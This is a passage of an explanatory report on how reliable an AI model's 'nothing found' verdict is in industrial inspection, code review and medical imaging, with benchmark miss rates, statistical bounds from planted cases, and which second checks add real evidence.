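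An ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.82 on the same images, so the task was possible. Baeuerle and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between greyscale ultrasound images and the photographs that such models usually learn from. Newer models may do better, but the 0.99 on public images did not predict this failure.

Even a specialised detector can have an unstable miss rate. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), a detector caught between 45.5% and 87.9% of small point defects, depending on the random seed. Its AUC varied by only about 0.006, because AUC measures how the detector ranks items, not how many defects score above the chosen threshold.

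*M3-AD* (2026) reports that models do worse on structural faults and missing components than on visible surface defects. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, had a balanced accuracy (the average of *s* and *t*) of 87.3% on textures, 73.8% on workpieces and 77.5% on electronics. These figures are only indirect evidence, because they are broken down by product type, not fault type. Electronics could be harder for other reasons, such as small parts.

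For building sites, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* cites a system that reasoned correctly from the safety rules but identified hazards correctly in only 57% of cases. That figure doesn't give *s* or *t*. The paper itself studies false alarms about workers being struck by machinery, which models raise because workers and machinery often appear together in dangerous scenes. These false alarms waste time, but the same tendency could do more harm when the hazard is something missing. If models expect workers on a site to wear helmets, they could overlook a missing one.

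### Code review

Code review has better data on misses, because later repairs show where the bugs were. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, traced bugs that people had confirmed back to the code changes that introduced them. They gave AI agents 1,000 such changes from public projects without telling them there was a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

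The best agent missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, and about 36% of those that people found only afterwards. Once a human reviewer has passed a change, bugs are less common but those that remain are harder to find, so a detection rate measured on all bugs is too optimistic for a model used as a second check. Performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the rest of the project.

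*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on 174 changes and reported much lower detection rates. The best agents, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the known bugs. Both did better on severe bugs (46% and 49%) than on medium ones (27% and 26%). The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful, so the quality of a tool's comments doesn't show how much it missed. The two benchmarks' results probably differ because both the models were newer and the bugs were different, which is another reason not to rely on a detection rate from someone else's test.

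Some other tests measure how many of human reviewers' concerns AI tools cover. Current tools covered about 40% in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026). *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on the files that tell coding agents how to work, and they covered only 1.3% to 3.9%. The reviewers did best on outdated content, which they could check against the project, and hardly ever questioned whether an instruction was justified or worth having.

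These rates don't show how far to trust a review that finds nothing, because a review can miss the known bug and still list other concerns. To measure how reliable an empty review is, researchers would have to give agents code changes with and without bugs and compare how often each kind of change gets an empty review. The bug categories used by Pereira and colleagues also don't separate wrong code from missing code, such as a forgotten validation check, so they can't show whether agents are worse at detecting missing code.

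A closer match is the use of models to dismiss warnings from conventional bug-finding software. If a model wrongly judges that a warning is not a bug, a real bug is missed. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method was 93% to 94% accurate on industrial code, but its recall stayed below the 90% that companies expect. The study concludes that a model could replace one round of manual review, but not all of them.

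None of these benchmarks covers log monitoring, and their rates can't be applied to it. Most stretches of a log contain no incident, so the base rate is probably much lower than in code review, and accuracy is therefore an especially poor guide.

### Planting known cases

Since detection rates vary this much, an organisation has to measure *s* on its own material. It can do so by mixing cases with known faults into the normal work and counting how many the model finds. If the model finds all *n* of them, its true miss rate *m* may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

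(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

No misses in 300 cases means a miss rate of at most about 1%. Three misses in 300 raise that upper bound to 2.6%, and no misses in 30 cases only shows that the miss rate is below about 10%. In the example with a base rate of 30%, a miss rate of 1% would reduce the chance of a crack after a report of "no crack" from 4.3% to about 0.45%.

This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the faults the model will meet. Three hundred photographs of the same crack are closer to one case than to three hundred. Testing only large, obvious cracks doesn't show whether the model can find smaller ones, so the planted set should include the smallest fault that matters, and the bound should be calculated separately for each important type of fault. Material from public collections is a poor substitute, as the factory images showed. Yang and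 colleagues recommend that software teams build a test from their own project's history, which contains real bugs with known repairs.

Omissions are hard to plant in test documents. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact could still be recovered from the rest of the note or the text no longer read naturally. An obvious gap makes the test too easy, and if the note still contains the fact, a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) gives a language model detailed instructions for planting omissions in radiology reports, including that the result must stay clinically plausible, but someone still has to check that the finding is gone.

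The organisation also needs cases without a fault to measure *t*, but fewer of them, because an error in *t* barely affects the multiplier. It has to repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the camera changes. A new model is usually better, as it was in code review, but the old model's results can't show whether it is. Thresholds are also specific to the material. When Fox and colleagues moved their methods from the planted notes to notes from real AI scribes, none of the thresholds carried over.

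### Why asking again adds little

Asking the same model twice seems like a cheap way to reduce misses. How much it helps depends on whether the second answer can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose two checks each have *s* = 0.90 and *t* = 0.95, their mistakes about sound welds are independent, and 30% of the welds are cracked. The chance of a crack after both say "no crack" depends on how often the second check misses a crack that the first one missed:

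| Second check misses | Chance of a crack after two "no" answers |
|---|---|
| 10% of the cracks the first one missed (independent) | 0.5% |
| 50% of them | 2.3% |

If the second check simply repeats every answer of the first, the chance stays at 4.3%.

Running the same model on the same photograph again adds almost no new information. If its image encoder doesn't pick up a hairline crack, every answer starts from the same incomplete information. Repetition can average out the randomness in how the model words its answer, but that randomness is usually a small part of the problem. Fox and colleagues asked their judges about each clinical note eight times and combined the answers. The yes-or-no judge that checked accuracy and completeness went from catching 40.3% of omissions to only 42.3%, with false alarms almost unchanged at about 32%. The judges gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2%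 of the time.

Longer reasoning about the same image isn't reliable either. In *M3-AD*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B had a balanced accuracy of 62.9%, compared with 63.7% for the ordinary version. For the 4B models, the figures were 57.3% and 72.1%. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much. In the X-ray test, Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those contained an error. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) cites a possible reason: after step-by-step reasoning, a model's probabilities may reflect agreement with its own argument more than uncertainty about the image.

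Using several different models is better than using one, but they make some of the same errors. Wang and Li combined their six models by counting how many mentioned each finding. The last column of the table uses the formula and the base rate in their X-rays, where each finding was present 13% of the time on average.

| Report a finding if it is mentioned by | Findings missed | Absent findings reported | Chance that an unreported finding is present |
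|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 model | 12.4% | 32.9% | 3% |
| At least 2 models | 30.0% | 14.9% | 5% |
| At least 3 models | 53.0% | 5.4% | 8% |
| At least 4 models | 72.7% | 0.8% | 10% |
| All 6 models | 85.1% | 0.0% | 12% |

Requiring several models to agree on a finding removes invented findings, but it also removes real ones that only one model detects, so a report that nothing is there becomes almost no evidence of absence. Someone who wants to trust such a report needs a rule that sends the image to a person if even one model reports a finding.

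Even with that rule, all six models missed the same 12.4% of the findings. The published rates imply that a single model missed 56% on average, so if the models had missed findings independently, all six would have missed at most about 3%. Some findings are hard to see on an X-ray, and a seventh model of the same kind would probably miss most of those too.

Agreement between models is equally weak evidence when they read each other's work. *Refute-or-Promote*, a 2026 paper on finding security flaws with AI, describes more than 80 agents, some of them told to look for objections, that unanimously endorsed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The paper reports that the flaw didn't exist and that a single practical test settled the matter. The agents' mistake was a false affirmation, but a long chain of agreement is no more reliable when the verdict is "no flaw".

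A model making a second check should at least not be shown the first check's answer. In one example, *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) showed three models a photograph of a glass bottle with a chipped rim, next to a photograph of an intact bottle. All three gave "defect" a probability of at least 96%. Adding a sentence that said the image did not show the chip lowered the probability to 10.7% for Qwen3.8-27B and 17.6% for Clef, and both changed their answer to "no". The third model stayed at 87.5%. This is only one example, but an inspection note saying "no damage found" could have the same effect on the next model that reads it.

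Rewording the question is slightly more useful than repeating it. *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of small models for industrial inspection, found that ordinary differences in wording could turn a correct answer into a false negation. A "no" that changes with the wording deserves little trust, but a consistent "no" may still be wrong because the model may miss the fault every time.

### Checks that bring new evidence

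A check adds more when it uses information the first answer didn't, and the best source is often a different measurement. A CT scan can show fluid that a chest X-ray hides, an ultrasonic test can find a crack under paint, and running a program can reveal a bug that is hard to spot by reading the code. AI reviewers could do more of this themselves. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the agent with Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching. A second photograph from another angle also helps, since it may show what a worker or machine part hid in the first.

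An independent detector looks at the same image but has different weaknesses. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that takes a text query and returns boxes around matching regions. The detector is given four wordings of the query for each object, such as "a photo of" and "an image containing" the object. If the object is there, the boxes should land in the same place each time, whereas a chance match with a shadow tends to move when the wording changes. The score is the geometric mean of the match strength and the agreement between the boxes, so a low value for either lowers it. For example, a match strength of 0.9 and an agreement of 0.1 give a score of 0.3.

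This raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B on adversarial POPE by 3.2 percentage points. It also cut the share of captions with an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%, but it can't add objects that the model left out of a caption. When the model answers "nothing there", the detector is most useful if it disagrees, because a box that stays on the same spot in all four wordings gives a person a place to look. It means much less when the detector also finds nothing, because detectors miss things too. The organisation would have to measure the detector's miss rate with planted cases and find out whether it misses the same cases as the model. Tools that work differently can complement each other. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems and conventional analysers on 265 known security flaws and found that different methods caught different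 flaws.

Asking where the model looked can expose a gap in coverage. If the model has to return a crop of each weld it has judged, a person can see that one weld is missing, blurred or behind a pipe. This tests the condition from the beginning, that the photograph would have shown the fault if there were one. A written account of what the model examined is much weaker evidence, since models can describe an X-ray that nobody sent them. A box around a defect can also be in the wrong place even when the defect is real. On MPDD, IndusAgent flagged 95.4% of the defective items but drew an accurate box for only 38.6%. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LDU-Bench*, likewise found that models that sorted defective from sound chip images fairly reliably often couldn't locate or explain the defect. So a wrong location is not a good reason to dismiss an alarm.

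Forced choice reveals evidence that a biased answer hides, as in the experiment with absent lamps. An inspector can show the model a photograph of the part next to one of a sound part and ask which has a crack. A model with a d′ of 1.9 and no preference for either position would pick a cracked part over a sound one 91% of the time. If both parts are sound, it guesses, choosing each photograph half of the time. When it picks the reference photograph, the odds that the inspected part is cracked fall to about 0.18 of what they were (0.09 / 0.50). By comparison, a "no" from a model that almost never reports a crack leaves the odds nearly unchanged.

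More reference photographs help only up to a point, because every comparison uses the same photograph of the inspected part. Forced choice also can't supply evidence that the model never extracted. In the factory test, Gemini had an undamaged component for comparison and still failed.

A probe can likewise add evidence to a "no" if it separates cracked from sound welds better than the model's answers do. But its signal comes from the same image encoder, so it can't reveal a crack the encoder lost. For most commercial models, only the developer has the access needed to run a probe. A probe also has to pass the same planted cases as the model before anyone relies on it.
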